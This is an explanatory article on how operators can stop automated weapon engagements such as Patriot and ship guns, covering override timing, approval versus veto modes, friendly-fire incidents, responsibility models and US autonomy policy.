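# Human override of automated weapon engagements and the investigation of incidents

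## How an automated engagement works and where a person can stop it

Air-defence missiles, the rapid-fire guns that protect warships, and military targeting software can pick out a target and begin or recommend an attack faster than a person can check the facts. Armed forces adopted this automation because a missile or low-flying jet leaves very little time to do this by hand, but they kept people at the controls who can approve, forbid or break off an attack. An *override* is any human action that prevents or ends an attack the system has recommended or begun. It matters most when the system or the crew is wrong about the target, and such mistakes have killed friendly aircrew and airline passengers.

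An *engagement* is an attack on one target, from the decision to fire until the weapon hits or misses, or someone stops the attack. The American Patriot missile system, in service since 1984, is a good example because its manuals are public and its two modes give the operator nearly opposite jobs. *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a U.S. Army field manual, describes the system most fully, but it was written when Patriot defended only against aircraft. Upgrades from 1988 onward added defence against short-range ballistic missiles, so the switches and settings below are those of the early system, and later versions may differ in detail.

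A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a single crewed cabin. Two people sit at screens in the cabin. One starts and monitors engagements; the other makes sure that the battery does not fire on friendly aircraft. A battalion headquarters with two similar screens coordinates up to six batteries.

### From radar echo to identified target

The radar sweeps its sector, and when it receives a steady echo the computer opens a *track*, a running record of one detected object with its position, speed and course. The operator sees the track as a symbol on a map. The battalion's computer compares it with tracks from other batteries to avoid counting one aircraft detected by three radars as three aircraft. A track is an inference from radio signals, and a *false track* corresponds to no real object. The operator can delete a track, but this is a weak way to stop an engagement because,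 if the radar is still searching that part of the sky, it will probably detect the object again and the computer will open a new track.

*Classification* is the system's judgement of what kind of object the track is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, thought this step especially prone to error. Patriot took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a nuclear-age system designed to intercept warheads at the edge of space, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded and ambiguous airspace. A wrong label matters because a crew may have permission to fire at one class of object and not at another. The operator can call up the track's flight history and question the label, if there is time.

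*Identification* is the separate judgement of whether a track is friendly, hostile or unknown. Patriot can leave this to the operator or use a points system. Before the battle the crew loads the criteria, which include safe corridors for friendly aircraft, prohibited areas and zones from which an enemy would come. A track gains points for meeting friendly criteria and can lose them for breaking the rules or jamming the radar. Every few seconds the computer labels the track based on its total. The point values come in three fixed sets, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. A track can therefore appear as "hostile" on the screen because its score has fallen far enough, even if nobody has seen the aircraft do anything hostile.

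*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides from MIT, describes console lights that are green for friendly, amber for unknown and red for hostile. An operator who disagrees with a label can change it, and the operator's label generally overrides the computer's. But in the automatic identification mode, pressing "unknown" clears the old label and makes the software rescore the track, which may well come back as hostile. An operator who is unsure but wants to protect the aircraft has to mark it as some kind of friend.

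### What an IFF reply proves

The strongest evidence in the score comes from *IFF* (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. The older military modes, and the civil system that grew out of them, reply with a short number. Mode 4, the mode that mattered for Patriot, is encrypted, and a valid reply makes a track a "true friend" regardless of its score. NATO countries began moving to its successor, Mode 5, around 2016.

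A correct encrypted reply is good evidence of a friend, because an enemy should not have the key. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy. The transponder may have failed, the pilot may have switched it off or loaded the wrong code, or the equipment that sends the query may be faulty. An airliner carries no military key, and a light civil aircraft may have no transponder.

Silence is weaker evidence that an aircraft is an enemy when most aircraft in the sky are friendly. Suppose there are 990 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy ones, and one friend in twenty fails to answer. About 50 friends and all 10 enemies will be silent, so a silent aircraft is five times as likely to be a friend as an enemy. Real conditions can be worse than in this example. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the 2003 Iraq war and said many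 training exercises had already shown the problem. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, among about 60 Patriot batteries. The panel estimated that this created millions of possible encounters, enough for even very rare failures to result in *friendly fire*, an attack on one's own or allied forces.

### The rules and the queue

*Rules of engagement* are orders that say when and against what a force may fire. People apply them by judgement, but Patriot also holds a crude version of them in software, as a "weapons control status" that higher headquarters directs. The computer never attacks a track with any of the friendly labels. For the others, the 1987 settings work like this:

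| Status | Unknown track | Hostile track |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Automatic attack possible | Automatic attack possible |
| Weapons tight | No automatic attack | Automatic attack possible |
| Weapons hold | No automatic attack | Attack only on an operator's command |

The system defaults to "tight" if nobody selects a status. One switch puts the battery's whole sector on hold, except for zones with their own setting. This is the broadest stop available before launch, but it suspends automatic defence against real attackers as well as the doubtful track.

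Tracks that pass this check go through a threat assessment. The computer works out whether the target is heading for something the battery defends, then subtracts the missile's flight time from the time the target needs to get there. If a jet is 60 seconds from an airfield and a missile would take 25 seconds to reach the jet, the crew has 35 seconds to launch in time to protect the airfield. The computer ranks the targets and re-sorts them every second, but the operator's copy of the list keeps its old order until the operator presses a button. A blinking track number is the only warning that the order has changed.

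### Approval mode and veto mode

Up to this point, Patriot works in much the same way whichever mode the crew has chosen. The modes differ in what happens when nobody acts.

In *approval mode*, which Patriot calls semi-automatic, the weapon fires only if a person authorises it. The computer recommends an order of attack, and the operator selects a track and presses "engage". In *veto mode*, which Patriot calls automatic, the weapon fires unless a person stops it. The operator sees a countdown beside each target. If the crew is distracted or undecided, the weapon will therefore fire in veto mode but not in approval mode. Human-factors researchers also call approval mode management by consent and veto mode management by exception.

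In veto mode, the crew can set an "operator override time" of 0 to 30 seconds, which is the minimum time a target must stay on the displayed list before an automatic launch. A dash appears in front of the countdown when this wait is the only thing delaying the launch. At a setting of zero, the operator can still veto the launch in principle, but the system does not guarantee any time to do so.

Approval mode may not provide an independent human check. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) follows earlier research in dividing the work of a person and a machine into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers can automate each of these to a different degree. Patriot's mode switch mainly changes who makes the decision, while the track, the class label and usually the identity still come from the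 machine. Douer and Meyer ask how much responsibility remains with a person who has no other source of information and acts on what the system indicates. An operator in that position can refuse to fire but has little information on which to base a refusal.

Hawley has a different complaint about veto mode. He says it is close to all-or-nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement under way. The manual is consistent with this criticism. It lists many switches, but most are used in preparation or act on a whole sector, and those that protect a single aircraft are useful only to someone who has already noticed that something is wrong with its track.

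Hawley's account and the manual are harder to reconcile on which mode the Army wanted crews to use. Hawley recalls that guidance at Patriot's first fielding ruled out the automatic mode. By February 1987, the Army was calling it the preferred mode because of the intensity it expected in future wars. The guidance may have changed in those three years, or different parts of the Army may have disagreed. The manual is the better evidence for 1987.

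### Launch, flight and impact

Just before launch, the computer checks once more for a hold or cease-fire order and for any change in the track's identity. It also picks a launcher and sends a last IFF query. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the engagement, and a valid reply in one of the older modes puts it on hold. If the IFF equipment is out of order, the computer skips the query and continues the engagement. An operator can still prevent the launch by relabelling the track or ordering a hold.

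A Patriot missile remains under control after launch. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a later manual chapter, describes how the radar picks up the missile and opens a two-way data link between it and the computer in the cabin. The computer steers the missile towards the target until the missile's own seeker finds the target, when the link speeds up for the final approach. The operator sees the missile's symbol closing on the target and a countdown to intercept, and can abort the missile in flight.

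Another way to stop an engagement is to switch off the radar's transmissions, which destroys every missile the battery has in the air. It also erases all the battery's tracks, so a crew that saves a friendly aircraft this way loses sight of everything else, including any real attack.

An operator can abort a weapon in flight only if the communications link to it is working. One Patriot variant, built to chase jamming aircraft, can fly three times longer than the standard missile without that link, and presumably cannot receive commands from the ground during that time. Many smaller missiles guide themselves from launch and receive no further commands. Ordinary gun rounds have no receiver and cannot be steered. The operator of a ship's gun can stop the next round, but those already in the air will still come down somewhere, regardless of what anyone has since learned about the target.

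An engagement can continue after the first missile's predicted impact. If contact with the missile ends at the predicted moment, the system marks a probable kill. If no clear result follows within a set delay, it records a miss and considers the target for another attack. A friendly aircraft that survives the first missile can therefore be considered for attack again unless someone has corrected its label.

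### Three ways for the human check to fail

*Supervisory control* means monitoring an automatic system and intervening when needed, which is most of what a Patriot crew does in veto mode. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Hawley calls much the same thing "automation misuse" and stresses that a long run of correct results encourages it.

Automation bias is most visible when a system misclassifies an object and the operator, who could have caught the error, accepts it. The standard example is the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003.

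An operator can also misread correct data. The system has the right altitude or course on record, but someone in the crew believes and reports something else. This happened in 1988 aboard USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The two kinds of failure can look identical afterward, since both end with a person consenting to an attack on the wrong aircraft. To tell them apart, investigators need a recording of what the system displayed to compare with what the crew believed at the time.

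In other cases the operator wants to stop the weapon but cannot. The stop command may not work, or it may come after the rounds have left the barrel. Automatic ship guns are the most prone to this kind of failure, as happened in a 1989 exercise when fire from USS *El Paso* struck USS *Iwo Jima*. The operator needs an earlier warning or a stop that takes effect sooner, because better judgement at the console would not solve the problem.

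## Working out how much time the operator has

The *override window* is the time between the first usable sign of a mistake and the last moment at which a stop still works. An operator can prevent a mistaken attack only if the window is longer than the time he or she needs to respond:

**last effective stop − first usable sign > notice + understand + decide + act**

The operator's window for stopping a mistaken engagement opens when evidence of the mistake reaches them in a readable form. If the computer mislabels an airliner 10 seconds after detecting it, and the only evidence against the label is a turn the airliner makes 15 seconds later, the window opens when the operator can see the turn. It closes slightly before the last moment the weapon can physically be stopped, because a command takes time to pass through the equipment. If the evidence arrives after the last moment a command could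 work, the window is negative.

Engineers usually start with the threat. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) divides the time that an incoming weapon allows among the steps of an engagement, from finding the target to assessing the result. Its simulations ranged from human decisions in a low-stress scenario to full automation in a high-stress one. The paper lists the timing of human decisions as future work. This is a large gap, because the right-hand side of the inequality consists entirely of that timing.

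### How long people take

Public timings of air-defence crews are scarce, so the best figures come from laboratory volunteers, drivers and airline pilots.

The time to act has a fairly firm lower limit of about a fifth of a second, the least anyone needs to notice an expected signal and press a button. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) describes this simplest case, in which a person waits for a stimulus and responds as soon as it appears. Francis Galton measured less than 0.19 seconds in young people in the 19th century. Recent large studies have found longer times, partly because computers add delays. An operator who has to pick one track out of dozens and change its label will need longer.

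The time an operator takes to notice an unexpected error is much harder to measure, because there is no obvious point to start timing from. Most studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car start timing at an alarm. Many real interventions have no alarm, so *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) times the driver's first action against the moment when the automation disengaged. This workaround is sensible, but it does not measure how long the driver took to notice the problem. A weapon crew without an alarm might notice a false label within a second, or might not notice it at all.

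When an alarm marks the start, researchers can time the whole sequence. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on drivers and defined takeover time as the interval from the alarm to the first deliberate use of the steering or brakes. One analysis of 520 cases found a mean of 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers were generally faster when the situation was urgent and slower when absorbed in a side task. Most distributions had a long tail of slow responders, so a designer who allows only the mean time will give some people far too little time.

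The driver's first movement may also come before they have understood the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reviews experiments that varied the length of the warning. In one, drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning but most safely with 7. Another team found that drivers' awareness of the situation was best with 16 to 30 seconds. Warning length doesn't directly measure understanding, but these results suggest that a person can press the right button well before knowing whether it is right.

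Some cars allow much less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two vehicles warned the driver about half a second before leaving their lane. The driver was meant to be the backup, but the average driver would have needed about five times as long.

Pilots provide the best evidence on deciding under pressure. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, note that its logic assumes the pilot will start to respond after 5 seconds. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, compared that assumption with a year of European radar data. Eight seconds after the alarm, 38% of aircraft had reached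 the required rate of climb or descent and 34% were moving in the opposite direction. At 12 seconds, 55% had reached the required rate, 18% were still moving in the opposite direction, and the share of excessive responses had risen from 4% to 11%.

These figures make pilots look slower than they are. In *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), a fuller report on 1,176 alarms, Michalski and Drozdowski calculate that an aircraft in level flight needs 3.1 seconds to reach the required descent rate after a 5-second reaction. Even a model pilot would therefore take 8.1 seconds and just miss the 8-second mark. Ignoring an alarm is not always a mistake either. Londner and Moss point out that American pilots may decline to follow one if they can see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. They also cite a finding that about half of American alarms occur when the aircraft are already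 a standard safe distance apart.

Even with those allowances, 12 seconds was not enough for many trained pilots who had an alarm and an explicit instruction. A weapon operator overriding a false label has a harder decision, because the machine is recommending the opposite action. Delays can also be much longer than in these studies. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that after USS *Gettysburg* fired on two American jets in December 2024, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

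### A missile example

Suppose a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the sea and an object approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the object until it is fairly close. For heights in metres, a standard approximation that allows for the slight bending of radar waves gives the detection range in kilometres:

**range ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √object height) = 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24) ≈ 27.6 km**

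At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the object will reach the ship in 92 seconds. The crew cannot use all of that time. Assume that:

- the system needs 10 seconds to form a track and label it as a hostile missile;
- the ship's interceptor averages 600 metres a second;
- the crew wants the first interception to happen 12 km away, to leave room for another attempt;
- an abort command works until 2 seconds before interception.

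These inputs are illustrative and do not describe a particular ship. The object reaches the 12 km point 52 seconds after detection. The interceptor needs 20 seconds to get there, so it must leave the ship 32 seconds after detection.

| Event | Seconds after detection |
|---|---|
| Radar detects the object | 0 |
| System labels the track hostile | 10 |
| Last launch for interception at 12 km | 32 |
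| Last effective abort | 50 |
| Interception | 52 |
| Object would reach the ship | 92 |

Of the 92 seconds, only 22 fall between the label and the launch. If the crew takes 15 of those to decide, it has 7 left. If the crew can abort the weapon in flight, the window ends at 50 seconds instead of 32 and lasts 40 seconds instead of 22.

An abort option matters most when the evidence comes late. Suppose the object is a friendly aircraft, and the first sign of this is a turn at 25 seconds. Without an abort option, the operator has 7 seconds to act, which is longer than the average driver needed but shorter than the time in which most pilots complied with TCAS. With one, the operator has 25 seconds. If the turn comes at 35 seconds, the interceptor is already in the air and only an abort can save the aircraft.

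In an MIT thesis analysing the 2003 Tornado shootdown, McCarthy set a formal safety requirement that the operator must have enough control to end an engagement already under way. The calculation supports that requirement, as long as the abort is quick to use and the crew keeps watching the target after launch.

A faster object can leave the operator no time to decide. At twice the speed of sound, the same object would reach the 12 km point in about 23 seconds. The interceptor would have to leave 3 seconds after detection, 7 seconds before the system had labelled the track. The crew would have to accept a closer interception or let the machine fire with almost no time for review. Newer weapons make this worse. JAPCC's *An Operator's View on the Hypersonic Threat*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, warns that existing systems, including Patriot, were not designed for threats that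 manoeuvre in the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Those weapons often fly higher, where radar can detect them from further away, so the 27.6 km in this example does not apply to them.

### A gun example

A ship's gun leaves the operator far less time once it starts firing. The American Phalanx, an automatic gun for last-ditch defence against missiles and aircraft, fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. At that rate, 75 rounds a second, the gun will fire about 110 rounds if the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react to a mistaken burst. Even with the fastest laboratory reaction, a fifth of a second, it will fire 15.

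The 1.5-second reaction time is an assumption, and a fairly generous one to an operator who is not expecting the gun to fire. An older version of the gun aboard the Japanese destroyer *Yuugiri*, which shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target in 1996, fired 3,000 rounds a minute. It would have fired 75 rounds in the same reaction time.

Rounds already in flight make the position worse. If they average 1,000 metres a second and the target is 1.5 km away, the first round arrives just as this operator stops the gun, and all the others are still on their way. Stopping the gun after the first shot shortens the burst, which may save people further along the gun's path, but it cannot prevent the first hits. To prevent those, the warning has to come before the gun fires, while it is still turning or tracking. At Lohatla in South Africa in 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers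 in a burst too short for anyone to interrupt.

### The two figures for the Tornado

Published figures for how long the Patriot crew had to decide in 2003 differ by a factor of about six. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage", according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). FlightGlobal (2004) reported less than a minute and added that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, put the decision time at less than 10 seconds.

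The two figures may describe different intervals. The board's minute could be the time available, from when the threatening symbol appeared until the last useful moment to fire at a real missile. Hawley's figure could be the time left after a later event, such as a recommendation to fire, or the time the crew took. His figure is harder to interpret because his sentence is about decision times against ballistic missiles, whereas Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. Neither source gives the start and end of its interval, and McCarthy's timeline lists the events in order without clock times.

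Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 policy proposal, treats the 10 seconds as the whole interval from detection to impact. Hawley does not say this, and it is hard to reconcile with the distance. FlightGlobal reported that the battery destroyed the aircraft from a range of 25 km. Even if detection and the decision took no time, a missile would have to average 2.5 km a second to cover that distance in 10 seconds, which is more than seven times the speed of sound and faster than Patriot missiles fly.

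The difference affects what a better procedure could have achieved. With a minute, the crew might have used its radio relay to ask the neighbouring battery about the track, but with less than 10 seconds it could have done little more than read the display. The board concluded that a delay in firing would probably have led the system to reclassify the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the length of delay needed is not in the published summary. Neither figure can be accepted as the length of the override window without the engagement log.

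### What buys time, and what it costs

Detecting the object earlier is usually the easiest way to give the operator more time. If the radar in the missile example stood 40 metres above the sea instead of 20, it would detect the object at about 35 km and give the crew another 25 seconds. Each extra metre of height adds less, because range grows with the square root of height, and a ship can carry only limited weight high on its mast. A radar on an aircraft can detect objects much further away, but the aircraft has to be in the air at the right time.

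A system can also warn earlier by raising the alarm on weaker evidence, but this causes more false alarms. Liang and colleagues found a similar problem in cars, where drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer, since outcomes improve with extra time only up to a point.

Outside data can let the operator start deciding sooner without delaying the weapon. The Tornado board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. But if a crew has to ask for information, asking and waiting for the answer take time. Hawley raised this problem about a proposed Patriot command post with more staff and better information, saying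 the Army had to show both that the post improved decisions and that it could make them quickly enough.

Delaying the launch gives the operator more time but weakens the defence. In the missile example, the object and the interceptor close at 900 metres a second, and each second of delay brings the interception 200 metres nearer to the ship. If the crew needs 5 seconds to judge each result before firing again, and interception is useless within 3 km, a launch at 32 seconds allows three attempts, at about 12, 7 and 3.7 km. The crew can wait roughly another 7 seconds and still have three attempts. A delay of 15 seconds allows only two.

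If each interceptor has a 70% chance of success, independently of the others, a real missile has a 2.7% chance of getting past all three and a 9% chance of getting past two. The extra 15 seconds therefore more than triple the risk to the ship if the threat is real. The delay could still be worth it where friendly aircraft are common and attacks are rare, but it would be reckless under a heavy missile attack.

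Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a default minimum of 5 seconds between a machine's recommendation of lethal force and the engagement, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for systems that intercept incoming munitions. In the missile example, waiting 5 more seconds would still leave time for all three attempts, so the harm from a delay can be small. The benefit may also be small, because many drivers and pilots needed longer than 5 seconds, and a fixed delay doesn't help if evidence of a mistake reaches the operator only after the delay ends.

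An in-flight abort lets the crew launch on time and keep checking. If the crew aborts at 50 seconds and then discovers that the threat was real, the object is 12.6 km away. A new launch 5 seconds later would meet it at about 7.4 km, with room for one more attempt after that. The mistaken abort loses one of the three attempts, as the 15-second delay does, but the delay loses it in every engagement and the abort only when the crew uses it.

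## Choosing between human approval and human veto

The crew selects approval or veto mode beforehand, and this determines what happens if the operator does not respond before the override window closes. The weapon holds fire in approval mode and fires in veto mode. Approval mode therefore reduces the risk of firing on a friendly aircraft but increases the risk that a real attacker gets past. Veto mode does the reverse, so neither is safer in general.

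Some simple arithmetic shows when each mode makes sense. For a track that the system recommends attacking, let:

- **q** be the chance that the operator does not respond in time;
- **p** be the chance that the track is a real attacker;
- **M** be the harm done by a real attacker that nobody engages;
- **F** be the harm done by attacking a friendly or harmless object.

The expected harm from a late operator is q × p × M in approval mode and q × (1 − p) × F in veto mode. Since q appears in both, it cancels out, and veto mode does less harm when:

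**p × M > (1 − p) × F**

In the earlier IFF example, 10 of the 60 aircraft that failed to answer were enemies, so p was one in six. Veto mode would be better there only if letting an enemy through was more than five times as bad as shooting down a friend. If 99 out of 100 recommended tracks are incoming missiles, approval mode is better only if a mistaken shot is more than 99 times as bad as a missed attacker.

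This assumes that operators are equally likely to be late with real and false tracks. They probably hesitate longest when the evidence conflicts, so a slow answer is a weak sign that the track is false, which favours requiring approval. But a slow answer is not such a sign when the operator is busy with a dozen other tracks.

### When veto works better

A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defenders can handle one by one. In the missile example, the crew had 22 seconds between the hostile label and the last useful launch. If 12 such missiles arrive together and the operator needs 5 seconds to approve each engagement, the operator can approve only four in time. In veto mode, the system can engage as many as its radar and interceptors allow. The operator can still check only four, so the other eight engagements go ahead without review.

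Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode but accepts this argument. He thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles, and he warns about operators who trust the system too little to give it the freedom it needs in such an attack. He considers even a single ballistic missile engagement too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly, which makes approval mode difficult to use. A battery is also unlikely to meet a friendly ballistic missile, so p is high as long as the label is right.

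During the 2003 Iraq war, the Air Force imposed a very strict form of approval after Patriot's second friendly-fire incident. Batteries could no longer fire, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each engagement. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how many would have got through. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

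### When approval works better

In crowded airspace, many tracks are friendly or civilian and p is much lower. Hawley describes Patriot's engagement software as "brittle", meaning it applies fixed rules and performs badly in unusual or ambiguous situations. Studies he worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. He thinks people have to handle the ambiguous cases, if they have the time and expertise.

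Requiring approval also brings the decision to the operator's attention, because the system recommends an attack and then waits. In veto mode, the operator has to notice a problem without being asked, perhaps after hours in which nothing went wrong. Hawley considers people very poor at this kind of monitoring.

Pressing "engage" does not prove that the operator thought about the target. At United Nations talks, an American delegation argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little or no judgement (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). Hawley similarly says that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Approval mode therefore protects friendly aircraft only if the crew is willing and able to refuse.

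### Designs in between

Patriot's automatic mode was almost all-or-nothing, as Hawley complained, so a crew that needed automation against missiles had to accept far more automation than it could supervise.

One compromise is to use veto mode for a single class of target. By 2003, Patriot batteries could run in automatic mode for ballistic missiles only. This fits the arithmetic, since p is high for missiles and lower for aircraft. But the design depends on correct classification, because the target's label determines whether human approval or human veto applies. In the second friendly-fire incident, interference between radars created a false ballistic-missile track. When a battalion officer ordered launchers off standby, the system fired automatically and destroyed a U.S. Navy F-18.

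A more cautious version would use veto mode only when a second, independent sensor supports the classification, and require approval otherwise. Firlej and Taeihagh explain a related idea in American policy, that a weapon should stop or request more human input if it cannot complete an engagement in line with the operator's intentions. This helps when the system can detect its own uncertainty, but not when it assigns high confidence to a wrong classification.

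Another approach is to have humans decide before the battle. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, borrows the idea from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they would accept in case they later become unable to decide. Commanders would write an "advance control directive" that authorises certain actions in future situations. They would prepare it through exercises and simulations, slowing down fast engagements so that people could follow each decision.

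Advance orders give people time to think, which they do not have in the last 22 seconds before a launch. They also leave a record of who authorised what. They are weakest in situations nobody foresaw, where fixed rules are also most likely to fail. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems will behave predictably enough for such orders to work. For Patriot-like weapons, advance orders look more useful for narrowing what the system may attack than for replacing the operator's ability to stop it.

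### How much difference the operator makes

Both modes give a person the final word. Douer and Meyer designed their Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, to estimate how much that final word affects the outcome. In their main example, a weapon detects objects and labels each as a target or a non-target, and a person then decides whether to attack. The model needs four inputs:

- the proportion of objects that are really targets;
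- how well the machine distinguishes targets from other objects;
- how well the person does so;
- the costs and benefits that the person and the machine's designers attach to right and wrong decisions.

The standard measure of how well a detector distinguishes targets from non-targets is *d′*, the difference between its average readings for the two, in standard deviations. A detector with a *d′* of 0 performs no better than chance. With a neutral threshold, a detector labels 69% of each kind of object correctly at a *d′* of 1 and 87% at a *d′* of 2.3.

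The model assumes that the person combines the machine's label with some evidence of their own. If the machine says "target", a rational operator needs less evidence to attack; if it says "non-target", the operator needs more. The human share in the outcome is then:

**human share = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X)**

Here X is the operator's decision, Y is the machine's label, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X), calculated as −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) over the possible decisions, is the uncertainty about the operator's decision before the label is known, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The human share is 0% if the operator always follows the label, because no uncertainty remains, and 100% if the operator's decisions are unrelated to the label.

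Suppose 400 of 1,000 objects are targets, the machine's *d′* is 2.3 and the operator's is 1. Both treat a missed target as somewhat worse than a mistaken attack. The model then gives a human share of only 12%.

Under these formulas, the machine labels about 425 objects as targets, about 75 of them wrongly. An operator who makes the best possible use of the evidence will overrule only about eight of the 425. Five or six of those refusals prevent a mistaken attack, and the others let a real target go. Nearly 70 mistaken attacks therefore go ahead with the operator's consent. This happens because the operator's own evidence is usually too weak to outweigh a label that is right 82% of the time, not because the operator is careless.

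In Douer and Meyer's weapon example, the human share falls below 20% once the machine's *d′* is more than twice the person's, and is close to zero once it is more than three times the person's. To contribute more, the operator needs to be better at the task or have information the machine lacks. The model also assumes that the person's evidence is independent of the machine's, so a Patriot operator who sees only the system's own track data can contribute less than the model predicts.

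Approval and veto can get the same score in this model, because the score depends on what information the operator has and does not account for time. The model therefore cannot help a commander choose between the modes when the operator may not respond. The score is also an average over many decisions, so a 12% share does not mean an operator deserves 12% of the blame for a particular shootdown.

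### Testing the model on people

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions in two laboratory experiments, one with 60 students and one with 30. The students played factory inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed the machine's classification. Each student made 100 decisions with each of two machines, and the first 50 were mainly practice.

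| Experiment | Student's *d′* | Machine's *d′* | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| First | 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| First | 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| First | 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |
| Second | 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 43% |
| Second | 1 | 2.3, with many more alarms | 73% | 85% |

Across the six averages, the correlation between the predicted and measured shares was 0.98. This overstates the model's accuracy, because the measured share changed by only about 0.6 of a percentage point for each point of change in the predicted share. The model was least accurate when a weak human judge worked with a much better machine, which is the case that matters most for advanced weapons.

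The students' extra influence did not help them. With the accurate machine, the weaker students reached a combined *d′* of about 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so they would have done better by following the light. A large human share can therefore mean that a person is interfering with good advice, and designers should not treat the score as a measure of safety.

The machine in the last row of the table caught 99.6% of defective items but also raised an alarm for 65% of good ones. Only about half of its alarms were correct, so the students had to do much of the sorting themselves. Setting a weapon to recommend attacks this freely would also increase the operator's share of the work, but it would put far more friendly aircraft at risk.

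The students' tendency to overrule the machine too often may not extend to weapon crews. The students had up to 30 seconds for each decision, learned immediately whether they were right, and saw the accurate machine make mistakes in about one case in eight. A crew may go months without seeing a mistake, and Hawley found that Patriot crews trusted their system too much.

### What the rules require

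The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve every attack. Firlej and Taeihagh explain that American officials avoided the word "control" because it could suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. In their view, people can also exercise judgement through design, testing and training.

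The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Devitt points out that the definition includes weapons an operator can override. Patriot meets it in veto mode but not in approval mode.

A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the department's directive on autonomous weapons sets requirements but does not prohibit any particular weapon. People often mistake it for a ban. Senior officials must generally approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles are exempt. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart for those decisions and a working group to oversee them, but no major new limits.

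A newer version may already have replaced it. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a think-tank analysis, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and said that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". CSIS wants the definition to cover the whole chain of software that links sensors to weapons, which would matter for programs that recommend targets but do not fire at them.

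Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel approved some in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

Anthropic, an AI supplier, asked for stricter limits than the directive sets. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it must be free to use the models for any lawful purpose and that a supplier should not set limits on military operations. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court.

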